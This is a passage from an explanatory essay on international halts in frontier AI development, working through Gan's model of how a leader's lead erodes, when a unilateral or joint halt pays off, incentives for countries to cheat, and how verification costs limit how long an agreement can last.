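If the leader halts, a rival needs longer than the length of the lead to catch up, because it makes much of its progress by copying the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that if a six-month lead would last 12 months after a halt, about 80% of the rival's progress must at first come from the leader's discoveries. As the gap closes, less remains to copy. Gan infers the 80% from the six-month and 12-month estimates, so it doesn't independently support them. Lifland and colleagues also expect a US slowdown to slow China,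 whose companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal.

If the leader is about a year ahead of its rival, a shorter halt would keep it ahead but leave less time for another halt. After an eight-month halt, the rival would be only about four months behind. A country that halts first may use up time it will need later if the evidence proves alarming.

In the running example, let K be the expected loss from giving up some of the lead. Let k be the share of the closing probability that remains during the halt because the rival carries on. If everyone would respond to alarming evidence in the second period, halting first alone is better when

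C₁ + K < p × h × (1 − k) × (L − C₂).

A joint halt would remove both K and k if everyone complied, but countries would have to pay for verification. The table assumes the lost lead costs 2 and verification costs 1.

| First-period halt | Break-even h |
|---|---|
| No rival | 0.435 |
| Alone, rival adds no danger | 0.65 |
| Alone, a quarter of the closing probability remains | 0.87 |
| Alone, half of the closing probability remains | None |
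| Joint, everyone complies | 0.54 |
| Joint, with a 20% chance that the rival cheats | 0.65 |

In the last row, cheating erases the leader's lead and leaves half of the closing probability in place. The imperfect agreement is still much better than halting alone against the same rival.

The leader may lose its lead only temporarily. In Gan's model, a rival that keeps working during the leader's 36-month halt overtakes it, but the leader still reaches top-expert AI first after resuming. Once the rival is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's at the same capability. K is therefore large mainly if a rival could turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage, such as a military one. A stronger rival would leave the leader less time to halt. One with equal computing power would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

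### How long a joint halt could last

A joint halt can last longer than a halt by one country. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone halts for 12 months, and 27% if both halt for 12 months. The leader can't halt alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, but a joint halt of 24 months would cut the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its takeoff. If the other country also completes its takeoff, the risk after a 24-month joint halt is 79%.

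Each country still has a reason to cheat. Gan illustrates this with payoffs of 2.5 for each country if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 for a country that secretly develops AI without being caught in time. If it is caught in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1. Complying is the better choice when the chance of timely detection is at least 32%, because the expected payoff from cheating is then at most 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. A 32% chance would deter a country with these payoffs, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

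Cheating becomes harder to detect in time as the halt goes on, because countries keep adding computing power and a cheat could catch up faster. A cheat would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the halt, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, countries would never sign. Gan made up the payoffs and the monitoring costs, so these dates are illustrations rather than forecasts.

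They still make long halts difficult. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040, including a five-year pause from 2035. Such a pause would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's example, or limits on the growth of computing power.

Tan adds that monitoring could trigger a sprint near the end of a race, because a country that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that people who are losing a race take more risks. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so the country behind has less to fear from losing.

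Governments can prepare for a joint halt without agreeing to one. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that they track AI hardware, invest in chip monitoring, and exchange information about the locations of major data centers and the capabilities of internal models. These steps would also help each government judge whether its rival is approaching dangerous capabilities, and therefore when a joint halt is worth proposing.
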